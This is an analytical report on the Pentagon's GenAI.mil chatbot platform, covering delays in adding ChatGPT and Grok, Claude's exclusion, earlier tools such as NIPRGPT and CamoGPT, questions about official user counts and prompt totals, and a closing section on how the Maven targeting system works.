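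Most of ChatGPT's delay came from security work. Controlled information may not go into OpenAI's commercial service, so the company had to create a separate version for the department. Work on that began in February. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a frontier model for the site is an "arduous" process. Staff have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out.

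In June, OpenAI's Mohammed Husain still expected to launch ChatGPT on the platform in early July if the certification came through, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*. The launch took about eight weeks longer. Google avoided much of this wait because its cloud already had level 5 authorisation when GenAI.mil opened.

The reasons for Grok's delay are less clear. It presumably went through the same checks, but the department gave no explanation when it launched the chatbot. The product may also have changed. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised "real-time global insights" from X, Musk's social network, but the August announcement did not mention X. A live feed from a public social network would be awkward to connect to a closed government system, so the department may have dropped or postponed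 the feed.

Claude was never added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", DefenseScoop reported, but Claude remained unavailable on the site even after the ruling.

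*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 23 September 2026) lists Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and is the best guide to the line-up in December 2026. The models behind those names change more often than the names do. In the spring, for example, Gemini users could choose between 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, and 3 Flash, a quicker one.

### Wrong answers

Users found errors from the start. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that the site had helped him write standard operating procedures for his company, and that its output included points he had not thought of. He still proofread and fact-checked the results. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the drafts acceptable but generic, without the terms used in military doctrine.

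Both men could judge the drafts because they knew the subject. The required checking is much harder for someone who asks the chatbot because they don't know the answer. It also takes time, and people in a hurry will be tempted to skip it, especially after the first twenty answers turn out to be fine. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* warned of "a risk of overconfidence" in these systems.

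The stakes vary widely within unclassified work. A clumsy sentence in an award citation harms nobody, but some of the people who spoke to DefenseScoop worried about risk assessments for rifle ranges and weather analyses for drone flights, where an uncaught mistake could injure someone.

The site has three chatbots, so staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. When the answers differ, the user knows what to check. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text. All three may repeat the same outdated rule, so the contracting officer still has to check the regulation.

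### Too few chips

Every request to GenAI.mil uses computing power to run a trained model, a process called inference. A long document needs more computing power than a short question, and an agent that works through twenty steps may call the model twenty times or more for one task. The site's cost therefore depends on what people do with it as well as how many log in.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said at a conference in September 2026, according to Harper, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." Stanley said the whole industry was short of computing power, so the department cannot fix its shortage just by switching suppliers. Its planned data centres will take years to build.

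The site had shown signs of strain before that. Dahut had said that its first month passed with "zero latency issues and zero downtime", but by the spring Schaeffer found it slower than commercial chatbots, at speeds that seemed to vary with traffic. Hale (2026) reported in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that the Army brought back limits on AI use in July after troops used up their allowances faster than expected. Those allowances are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and by which suppliers commonly bill. The limits may have applied to other Army tools and not to GenAI.mil, but the underlying problem is the same.

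Stanley proposes matching the model to the job. Reformatting a list of phone numbers doesn't need the most powerful model, and a smaller one will usually do it faster and for less money. Grok already lets users make this choice with its "Fast" and "Expert" modes, and its "Auto" mode is meant to choose for them.

This is in tension with Hegseth's orders. He told all staff to use AI "every single day", promised them the most advanced models and made usage one of the main measures of success. An office that follows those orders has little reason to ask whether a task needs a frontier model, or any model at all.

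## Why did so many staff start using it?

Michael says use grew because AI had been hard to get at work until GenAI.mil opened. But parts of the department had been running their own chatbots for at least a year and a half by then, and one had attracted about ten times as many people as Michael's starting figure.

### The chatbots before GenAI.mil

The most popular tool was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024. Its name combines NIPRNet, the department's main unclassified network, with GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. It was open to people with a common access card, including those in other services. Military Times (2024) reported that by September 2024 more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had tried it, and that most users were already giving it their own documents to work from.

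The laboratory never meant NIPRGPT to last. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called the chatbot "a research experiment" and hoped that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. Some AI companies thought the Air Force was wasting money by building a chatbot when it could buy one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

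The Army first deployed CamoGPT in spring 2024. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, described a team of eight who ran freely available models from companies such as Meta and Mistral instead of training their own. Unlike GenAI.mil at launch, CamoGPT worked on both the secret and unclassified networks, but it still had no connection to the internet in August 2025.

In May 2025 the Army added a commercial product from Ask Sage, which it called the Army Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) reported that about 19,000 people joined in less than 45 days and suggested that a free trial had helped. After 30 days users needed a token to buy a subscription, and the Army had issued only a limited number, according to its *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The CDAO soon paid Ask Sage $10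 million to extend the product to the combatant commands and senior Pentagon offices.

Sailors and marines had fewer tools to choose from. The Navy's Amelia, from 2023, mainly helped with technical problems. Capt. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, told DefenseScoop that before GenAI.mil "there was no enterprise solution" for marines, meaning no tool for the whole service.

### Is the starting figure right?

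Michael has given different starting figures for the number of users. He said 80,000 in May and June, and fewer than 70,000 in August. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) dates the 80,000 figure to a year before May 2026, but three weeks after that report Michael dated it to December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

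Neither date fits if Michael meant everyone who had ever tried one of the department's chatbots. NIPRGPT had passed 80,000 users by September 2024. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it by the time the Air Force announced its closure, according to a spokesperson in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

| Tool | Users reported | Date of report | Source |
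|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | More than 80,000 | September 2024 | Military Times |
| Ask Sage workspace | About 19,000 | June 2025 | Breaking Defense |
| CamoGPT | 75,000 | August 2025 | Comanse |
| NIPRGPT | More than 700,000 | December 2025 | DefenseScoop |

NIPRGPT's final total contradicts the baseline by itself, so there is no need to add these totals together, which would count some people twice. The Air Force had some reason to make a tool it was about to close look good, but its count would have to be nearly ten times too high for Michael's figure to be right.

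The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that Michael's baseline counted regular users. WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* reports that about 4,000 people used CamoGPT on a given day, roughly one in nineteen of the 75,000 users the Army later reported. If the same share of NIPRGPT's 700,000 users were active each day, it would have about 37,000 daily users, and a weekly or monthly count could easily reach 70,000 or 80,000. This estimate is rough because CamoGPT probably had fewer than 75,000 users when WIRED was writing, so the true share of daily users was probably higher.

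Michael may instead have been using an old number for a single tool. His 80,000 matches NIPRGPT's count from September 2024, and CamoGPT's 75,000 falls between his two figures. Or he may have left NIPRGPT out because the Air Force regarded it as an experiment. He gave no definition with any of the three figures.

If the baseline counts regular users and the 1.7 million counts everyone who has ever logged in, the twenty-four-fold rise compares two different things. The 1.7 million is still about two and a half times the 700,000 people who had tried NIPRGPT, another department chatbot. GenAI.mil also grew much faster, reaching a million users in one month, while NIPRGPT took about eighteen months to reach 700,000.

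### "I want YOU to use AI"

On 9 December 2025, staff logged on and saw a pop-up window with a GenAI.mil logo, a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Lopez reported that others at the Pentagon suspected a cybersecurity test. Their caution was reasonable, because phishing attacks can look like this.

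Hegseth cleared up the confusion with an email to the whole department and a video on social media. Posters went up around the Pentagon showing him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam. In the email he said the site was live on the desktops of all troops, civilians and contractors, and that he expected them all to log in and start using it in their work immediately.

The same Army official said earlier chatbots had felt optional, whereas this one came with a "department-level mandate". But the mandate was loose enough to ignore. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit complained that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face", but said he didn't "feel forced to use it" and had decided not to until somebody explained which tasks it was for.

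The campaign reached people the older tools had missed. DefenseScoop spoke to troops in line units, which carry out a service's main missions, and found that some had never used a department chatbot. Others had been using public chatbots for paperwork such as performance reviews, which worried one official because sensitive data could leak that way. Some interviewees said more people knew about GenAI.mil than about the older tools because the department had advertised it so heavily.

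Some of the people who knew the technology best were the least pleased with the new site. One defence official said users were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to shut down. Several officials had known for months that a launch was coming but had not expected it to happen like this.

Nearly everyone started using the site without formal training. Lopez pointed beginners to online material there, but DefenseScoop's sources said in December that the department had provided no formal training. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list, Michael said. That was about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he claimed at the time.

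### The services fall in line

A Pentagon official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* that five of the six armed services had adopted GenAI.mil over their older systems by 2 February 2026. The exception was the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It was still developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, though its staff could also access GenAI.mil.

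The five services backed GenAI.mil to different degrees. The Navy called it its "mandated platform". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, a message to the whole service, committed the Marines to moving all "duplicative, general-purpose" use of generative AI onto the site. Marines could still use other tools, including the Army's. The Army, Air Force and Space Force announced their preference for GenAI.mil on social media.

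These endorsements came too late to explain the early growth. GenAI.mil already had 1.1 million users on the day the official confirmed the endorsements, and most of those users had joined before the Marine Corps sent its message in January. A service's endorsement may have mattered more to people who had hesitated, since a cautious commander would want to know that the tool would remain available.

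### Closing the old tools

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026. After GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force moved the closure up to 31 December 2025, which gave users three weeks to leave. They would lose their saved conversations and workspaces, and their uploaded files would not move to the new site automatically. The Air Force told them to save anything important but gave them no export tool. In a memo, it directed them to GenAI.mil "or other approved systems".

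If all 700,000 people who had ever used NIPRGPT had moved to GenAI.mil, they would make up most of its first million users. The number who moved must be smaller, because many had probably tried NIPRGPT once or twice and forgotten about it. But anyone who relied on it had a good reason to log in to GenAI.mil that December, even without an email from Hegseth.

The Army took away much less. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reports that the Army kept CamoGPT for research and testing, and that its Ask Sage workspace offered more than 23 commercial models. Soldiers who moved to GenAI.mil therefore still had other tools available. Comparing the Army's take-up with the Air Force's would be a good test of how much the closures mattered, but Michael did not break his total down by service.

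The other notable closure was GAMECHANGER, an old policy search application that the CDAO shut down on 26 June 2026. Its users were given a trial version of the search on GenAI.mil, with the full version due later in the summer. This drew people whose jobs involve looking up rules, including some with no interest in chatbots. It can't have added many to Michael's total, though. The CDAO already counted more than 1.6 million GenAI.mil users when it announced the move, so at most about 100,000 more could have joined for any reason by late August.

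### Sending experts to the units

The CDAO also set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to speed up adoption. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) names the task force's leaders as Capt. Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Capt. Anthony McHugh of the Air Force. The task force places technical experts inside military units to help fit AI into existing work. By July, they had worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

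This method suits the problem the Air Force leader described, of being told to use AI but not what for. An expert who spends a week with a supply section can see which forms take longest and show the staff how to draft them with a chatbot. But working unit by unit is slow, and could account for only a small part of the 1.7 million users. It is more likely to affect how much people do with the site after they join.

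Michael said his staff also write case studies of how people use GenAI.mil and circulate them to spread ideas. His examples included writing a job description and drafting an annual report for Congress from a pile of source papers.

### Access or orders?

Michael gave his fullest explanation for the growth on 12 June at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He said staff had not known where to find AI at work or what the rules allowed, although many were using it at home and knew what it could do. "So we just put it in front of them," he said.

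The troops who used public chatbots for their paperwork clearly wanted AI help at work, but Marines had no service-wide tool. Soldiers had CamoGPT, but the Army's newer commercial product required a subscription after the first month, and in April 2025 the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about security and data handling. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told a Potomac Officers Club audience in June 2025 that "everybody was doing a science project", Breaking Defense reported.

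Michael's statement in August that "it just wasn't accessible" is too strong, because 700,000 people in the department had used NIPRGPT. The department lacked one tool that everybody had heard of and had permission to use. Michael's June remark that it "wasn't really clear where to go" describes the problem better.

His explanation also leaves out pressure from leaders. Jacob Glassman, a senior department official, told DefenseScoop (2026) in April that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He also recalled telling a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. Access alone doesn't explain why that team used the site, since Glassman had told it to and it had too few people to do the work any other way.

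These causes are hard to separate because the new link, Hegseth's order and the closure of NIPRGPT all came within about three weeks. The nearest comparison is NIPRGPT's launch, which gave people access without an order from the secretary. In about three months, 80,000 airmen and guardians tried it. GenAI.mil drew more than twelve times as many people in a third of the time.

That comparison overstates the effect of orders. The 80,000 came only from the Air Force and Space Force, while GenAI.mil opened to the whole department at once. Chatbots had also improved by late 2025, and the senior Army official who spoke of a mandate thought Gemini was among the best models the department had provided. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The order and the publicity very likely persuaded several hundred thousand people to log in sooner than they otherwise would have, and also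 persuaded some people who would never have logged in otherwise.

Orders are a weaker explanation for why people come back. Someone told to log in can do so once and, unless a supervisor is checking, will return only if the site saves them trouble. Michael's argument about what people use at home is more convincing here. Joshua Marcuse, who works for Google's public-sector business, wrote in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, that staff got the Gemini 3.5 Flash model on 19 May, the same day as the public. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August. By late September an official was citing more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Hegseth's email was nine months old by then, so the arrival of two well-known products is a more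 plausible reason for the latest growth, though managers may have kept up the pressure.

Closing the older tools probably mattered least. It left NIPRGPT's regular users with little choice, but it can't explain why marines who had never had a service-wide chatbot started using one, or why soldiers joined while the Army's tools were still running.

### How much credit does the strategy deserve?

Officials tend to present the growth as a result of the January strategy. Michael gave his figure of 1.7 million when asked about the strategy, and the CDAO said it was moving GAMECHANGER to support it. Smith also wrote that the department's expansion of AI had accelerated since Hegseth released the strategy.

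But GenAI.mil opened about five weeks before the strategy was released, so the strategy came too late to explain the first million users, almost 60 percent of Michael's total. Marcuse wrote in the CNAS essay that the site opened 54 days after the launch order, which puts the order in mid-October 2025. His employer supplied the site's first chatbot, so he has an interest in praising the speed of the work, but he was also well placed to know the date.

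MeriTalk traced the launch to a presidential directive of July 2025. That summer, the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *Deterrence by Design* (2025), the Reagan Foundation's transcript of a forum held just before the site opened, Michael said the department was "vastly under utilizing AI" and promised to spread it through the whole department within "weeks to months, not years". Hegseth's January strategy put much of this existing plan into writing.

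The strategy more plausibly explains some of the growth after its release. The Marine Corps sent its message after the strategy came out, and the Navy cited the strategy's goal of an "AI-first" force when it made GenAI.mil mandatory. These decisions helped turn a new website into the department's standard tool. Growth was much slower in this period, with about 700,000 more users in the seven and a half months to Michael's speech. That does not mean the strategy failed, because the keenest people had already joined, and those who remained had probably already ignored a pop-up, a poster and an email from the secretary.

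## What does the figure of 1.7 million count?

The figure counts people who have used GenAI.mil at least once since it opened. When the department announced Grok on 31 August, it said the site had more than 1.7 million "unique users", MeriTalk reported. Executive Gov wrote that these users had accessed the site "since its launch nine months ago".

Each unique user counts once, no matter how often they return. The department can count unique users fairly accurately because everyone logs in with a common access card. A few people may count twice, such as reservists who also work for the department as civilians and carry a card for each job.

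A running total like this normally only goes up, so a sailor who tried the site in January and left the Navy in June is presumably still counted. It may also take very little to be counted. The announcements don't specify whether a person has to send a request or only open the page, and in December a pop-up on people's desktops linked straight to the page.

The number is too small in one respect, because it covers only one website. It leaves out a soldier who uses only the Army's Ask Sage workspace, or an analyst who uses AI only in the Maven Smart System. It also doesn't cover chatbots on the classified networks. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that the department was going to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too, according to Harper.

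The number of users depends heavily on how a user is defined. In a hypothetical office of twenty people, seventeen open the site in December to find out what the pop-up is about. By spring, six still use it in a typical week and three on a typical day, and two of those three use it nearly every day. The office could truthfully report seventeen, six, three or two users. Companies that run chatbots usually report weekly or monthly users, because a count of everyone who ever tried the product is a poor measure of how many kept using it.

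### How the total grew

Officials have given more than a dozen totals since January, and they don't always agree. The notes to PodRocket's podcast interview with Michael, *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), put GenAI.mil at over a million unique users in its first 30 days. Jacob Glassman, another official, gave the April figure in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Several figures date from May, including one in a War Department press release about classified networks and a higher one that the War Department (2026) reported from Michael's panel in Tampa. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports Stanley's figure from a conference on 30 June as 1.7 million, while Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports it as "almost" 1.7 million.

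| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Total | Wording as published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Notes to Michael's interview | Over 1 million | "unique users" | PodRocket |
| 2 February | A Pentagon official | 1.1 million | "unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Glassman | More than 1.2 million | "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | Press release | Over 1.3 million | "have used the platform" | War Department |
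| 14 May | Stanley, to Congress | Over 1.2 million | "users" | Stanley |
| May | Michael, in Tampa | About 1.5 million | "users" | War Department |
| 22 May (date of report) | Michael's office, on LinkedIn | 1.3 million | "users" | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | Michael | 1.5 million | "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | CDAO announcement | Over 1.6 million | "have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
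| 30 June | Stanley | 1.7 million, or almost | "users" | Edwards; Kelley |
| 26 August | Michael | About 1.7 million | People who now use AI | Breitbart |
| 31 August | Grok announcement | More than 1.7 million | "unique users" | MeriTalk |
| 22 September | Mazol | 1.7 million | "have used GenAI.mil" | Harper |
| 24 September (date of report) | The Pentagon's top AI officer | More than 2 million | users in "one week" | Graham |

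Most of the users joined early. The site had 1.1 million users on 2 February, 55 days after it opened, or 65 percent of the number Michael gave in August. It gained about 20,000 users a day over those 55 days, then roughly 1,250 a day over the next eleven weeks. These rates are approximate because officials round their totals.

Growth then picked up again, with about half a million new users between 23 April and 30 June. Nobody seems to have explained this second rise. A better Gemini model arrived on 19 May, and the department was sending experts to units, but neither looks like enough to attract half a million people who had not used the site all winter. A looser definition of "user" could also produce such a jump, though there is no direct evidence that the department changed its definition.

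The figures for May are hard to reconcile. Stanley told Congress "over 1.2 million" almost two weeks after the press release said "over 1.3 million". The simplest explanation is that his written statement was drafted earlier and not updated. The War Department's publicity can also lag. Its release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced on 9 February that the site had passed a million users, a week after an official had put the number at 1.1 million.

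Michael's 1.5 million is odder, because his office was still giving 1.3 million on LinkedIn at about the same time. He may have been counting more than GenAI.mil. The department's account of the Tampa panel describes "AI use across the department", which could include the Army's separate chatbots, and those could plausibly explain much of the difference. But Michael's 1.7 million in August matches the total for GenAI.mil alone, so he would have had to stop counting the other tools by then. He may instead have rounded up.

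The total barely changed after June. Stanley on 30 June, Michael on 26 August and Mazol on 22 September all gave a figure of 1.7 million. The change from "almost" to "more than" suggests that the site gained some tens of thousands of people over the summer. The site had therefore reached, or very nearly reached, Michael's total eight weeks before he announced it.

The plateau could mean that most people with a use for the site have already tried it. Glassman told DefenseScoop in April that use might never reach 100 percent, because the department employs many mechanics and other people who don't spend the day at a computer. If, for illustration, a third of a workforce of 3 million rarely sat at a desk, 1.7 million would be 85 percent of the rest. A flat total is therefore not necessarily bad news. Glassman called the number of users "an interesting indicator" but said it was not the one that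 concerned him most.

### Half the department, or more than half?

The 1.7 million users are 49 percent of the three and a half million people Michael cited in June and August, and 57 percent of the 3 million that Mazol used. Which percentage is fairer depends partly on whether the workforce figure includes contractors, since the May press release lists them among the site's users. DefenseScoop described the site as open to more than 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors. If that description is right, the 3 million includes contractors and 57 percent is the better figure. It could still be slightly too high, because "more than 3 million" is a rounded number and because people who have left the department are still counted as users but not as part of the workforce.

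### Where 1,775 percent comes from

In Tampa, Michael also said that AI use had risen by 1,775 percent in a year, from 80,000 users to 1.5 million. The August figures, fewer than 70,000 and 1.7 million, give an increase of more than 2,300 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is large mainly because the starting figure is small, and that figure is doubtful. The War Department described it as "an average of about 80,000 AI-users". An average makes sense for the number of people active in a typical day or month, but makes little sense for a running total. The wording supports the idea that the baseline counted regular users, while the 1.5 million counted everyone who had ever logged in.

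Mazol's account in September also indicates that the 80,000 probably included NIPRGPT users. He said roughly 80,000 people "were using generative AI" when the second Trump administration began, and he mentioned the tools built at the Air Force's laboratory, which made NIPRGPT.

Comparing similar groups of users gives much smaller growth. If the 80,000 were regular users, their nearest equivalent in 2026 is Mazol's estimate of half a million people who use generative AI nearly every day. That would be about a sixfold rise in nine months, which is respectable but far below the twenty-four-fold rise implied by Michael's August figures.

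### What 57 million prompts imply

The best public evidence of how much people use the site comes from totals that Michael's office posted on LinkedIn and CDO Magazine reported on 22 May. The site had handled more than 57 million prompts (typed requests) from 1.3 million users. Staff had uploaded over 6.9 million documents and started more than 870,000 sessions with AI agents.

This works out at about 44 prompts per user over roughly five and a half months. Since most users had joined by early February, the typical rate was perhaps two or three prompts a week. That is little use, because asking a chatbot for a draft, then a shorter version, then a different ending already takes three prompts.

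An average doesn't show how much use varies between people, and use of this sort is usually very uneven. If a tenth of the users sent four-fifths of the prompts, those 130,000 people would have sent about 350 each, or three every working day. The other 1.17 million would have sent about ten each in the whole period. The real split isn't public, but one like this would fit the totals and mean that most of the people in the headline figure had hardly used the site.

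The documents come to about five per user, and the agent sessions to less than one. Even if nobody started more than one session, at least a third of users had never tried an agent by May. The share must be higher, because some people surely used agents repeatedly. The agent tool was only ten weeks old by then, so low use is unsurprising.

Counts of agents vary even more than counts of users. Two weeks after the 1 May press release claimed "hundreds of thousands", Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed "over 60,000". At the end of June he put the number at more than 100,000. Some of these totals may include drafts that nobody ran. If there were 100,000 agents by late May, each had run fewer than nine times on average.

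### Did 1.5 million people use AI every day?

On 12 June, at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day". Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that GenAI.mil had "1.5 million daily users". DefenseScoop quoted the same remark but wrote more cautiously in its headline that 1.5 million people "use" the site.

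Constantin's phrase is a fair reading of what Michael said. The trouble is that the statement itself is almost certainly wrong.

Eleven days after Michael spoke, the CDAO put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at just over 1.6 million. For 1.5 million people to be using it daily, about 94 percent of those who had ever tried it would have to return every day. That is implausible, if only because many reservists and National Guard members serve part-time. Other users would have been on leave, at sea or in the field.

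The number of prompts is too low for 1.5 million people to have used the site daily before June. Users sent 57 million prompts in the roughly 115 working days between the site's opening and 22 May, or about half a million per working day. Even at one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would have reached that total in 38 working days. For Michael's number to be right, daily use must have at least tripled within three weeks, and risen far more if people sent several prompts at a time.

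He probably meant the total number of users and said "every day" loosely, as people do when something has become normal. He was speaking at a live event, and the rest of his answer was about access. But listeners had no way of knowing which he meant, and "1.5 million daily users" is a much stronger claim than "1.5 million people have tried it".

### Half a million power users

Mazol gave a more useful figure at a conference on 22 September. Of the 1.7 million, he said, "I would say we've got about half a million power users". He said he meant people who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day to do their jobs".

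Near-daily users make up 29 percent of the site's users and between 14 and 17 percent of the workforce, depending on which workforce total one uses. Their number also contradicts Michael's remark in June, three months earlier, because it is a third of the number he gave.

Mazol's phrases "I would say" and "seem" suggest that he was estimating, although the department's records could show exactly how many people logged in on, say, four days out of five. "Power user" also has no fixed meaning. Someone who asks for one synonym each morning would fit his description because they use generative AI every day, but most people would expect a power user to do more.

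Half a million daily users looks high compared with the prompt totals. Before late May, the site received only about half a million prompts per working day, so those users would have averaged one each. If each user sent a more realistic five prompts a day, about 100,000 people could have produced all of that traffic.

Use may well have grown a lot between May and September. The site got better models, ChatGPT and Grok arrived three weeks before Mazol spoke, and people who found the tool helpful had more time to make it a habit. Stanley's worry about running short of computing power also suggests rising demand. Still, half a million people sending five prompts every working day would produce more than 50 million prompts a month, nearly as many as the site had handled in its first five and a half months. A recent monthly prompt total from the department would show whether the estimate is about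 right.

For now, it is probably best to treat half a million as an upper estimate of the number of people who use the site heavily. Even so, it is a better measure of AI use in the department than 1.7 million, because it refers to people who have made the tool part of their work.

### Two million users in one week

Two days after Mazol's talk, Graham reported that GenAI.mil had seen more than 2 million users in one week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer. This seems to contradict the talk's total of 1.7 million, because a site can't have more users in a week than it has ever had. The two figures can't both be right if they count people in the same way and at the same time.

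Mazol may have been repeating an old total. Officials had been saying 1.7 million since June, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August could have drawn in many people he hadn't yet counted. This probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. The total was a little over 1.7 million at the end of August. To reach 2 million different people in one September week, the site would have needed up to 300,000 newcomers and a visit that week from everyone who had ever used it, including those who had since left the department.

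The problem gets worse under more realistic assumptions. If half of the earlier users came back that week, about 1.15 million users would have had to be new. Only 1.3 million of the 3 million staff had not yet tried the site, so nearly nine in ten of them would have had to join within about three weeks.

A count of visits would fit much better. If half a million power users log in on each of five working days, they alone make 2.5 million visits a week. The figure might also add up the users of each chatbot separately, so that someone who tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok in the same week would count three times. That would be an easy mistake to make in the first weeks after the site went from one chatbot to three. Or the running total may have passed 2 million that week and the wording became garbled.

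Of these, a count of visits or of users per chatbot seems the most likely, because either is consistent with Mazol's figures. The 2 million is the latest number in the series, but it would be a mistake to plot it on a graph that starts with 1.1 million unique users in February.

### How the department compares with other workplaces

American workers in general were also taking up AI quickly, which matters for judging whether the department's numbers are unusual. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 employed US adults in autumn 2025 and published the results in January 2026. Nearly half said they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12 percent daily.

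| Kind of use | US workers, autumn 2025 (Gallup) | The department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Nearly half, at least a few times a year | 49 to 57 percent, at least once since December 2025 |
| Weekly | About a quarter, at least a few times a week | Unclear; 2 million people would be 57 to 67 percent |
| Daily | 12 percent | 14 to 17 percent, "pretty much every day", by Mazol's estimate |

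The department is slightly ahead of the country in the first and last rows. The middle row is another reason to doubt that 2 million different people used the site in one week, because the department's weekly use would then be more than twice the national rate while its daily use was close to average.

Gallup counted only respondents who used AI at least a few times a year, while the department counts anyone who has visited GenAI.mil once, which makes its figure higher by comparison. But Gallup asked about AI of any kind, including tools that people use at work on their own initiative, whereas the department counts a single website, which has the opposite effect. Gallup also relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, while the department has log-in records, at least for its total.

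The ten months between the two sets of figures matter more than any of this. AI improved a great deal in that time and more people will have started using it at work, so a survey from September 2026 would probably show higher national rates and might erase the department's lead. The two workforces also do different jobs, with nurses, cashiers and lorry drivers in Gallup's sample and infantry and mechanics in the department, but it is hard to say which group spends more time on the kind of paperwork that chatbots do well.

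## How much of the use is for intelligence and fighting?

A total for GenAI.mil is weak evidence of how much the military uses AI in combat, because in August 2026 the site ran only on the department's unclassified network. Strike plans, intercepted calls and most spy-satellite pictures are classified secret or higher, so staff are not allowed to enter them on the site.

Some unclassified work does help with fighting. Stanley told Congress that agents on the site give guidance on the law of armed conflict, the rules on whom and what troops may attack. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America. Michael's total doesn't separate this kind of use from the rest, since it counts a captain who asks about the law of war and a clerk who wants a shorter email as one user each.

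People who work on intelligence and operations mostly need other software. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the department uses to combine battlefield data and find targets.

### How Maven works

When Project Maven began in 2017, analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The project's engineers thought software could search the video first. Google was an early supplier but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, took its place. That work produced the Maven Smart System, which most people now call Maven.

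Much of Maven's value comes from putting drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units in one place. Drew Cukor, an early leader of the project, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington think tank. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to Maven.

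Suppose analysts are hunting for a missile launcher that moves by road. Going by the department's public demonstrations, the work would run roughly like this:

1. The feeds arrive on a shared map.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, scan the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher.
3. An analyst checks the label, since the box may contain a fuel lorry.
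4. The user selects the launcher, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, by criteria such as time, distance and fuel.
5. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same feeds.

So a person decides whether the label is right, and then whether to strike. A demonstration can leave out the commanders and military lawyers who are also involved in real strikes.

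Analysts can reject a box that the software mistakenly drew around a lorry, but they will not see a launcher it failed to box unless they search the image themselves. Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for this technology, and the current ones are probably better. Stanley told Congress in May that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but gave no numbers.

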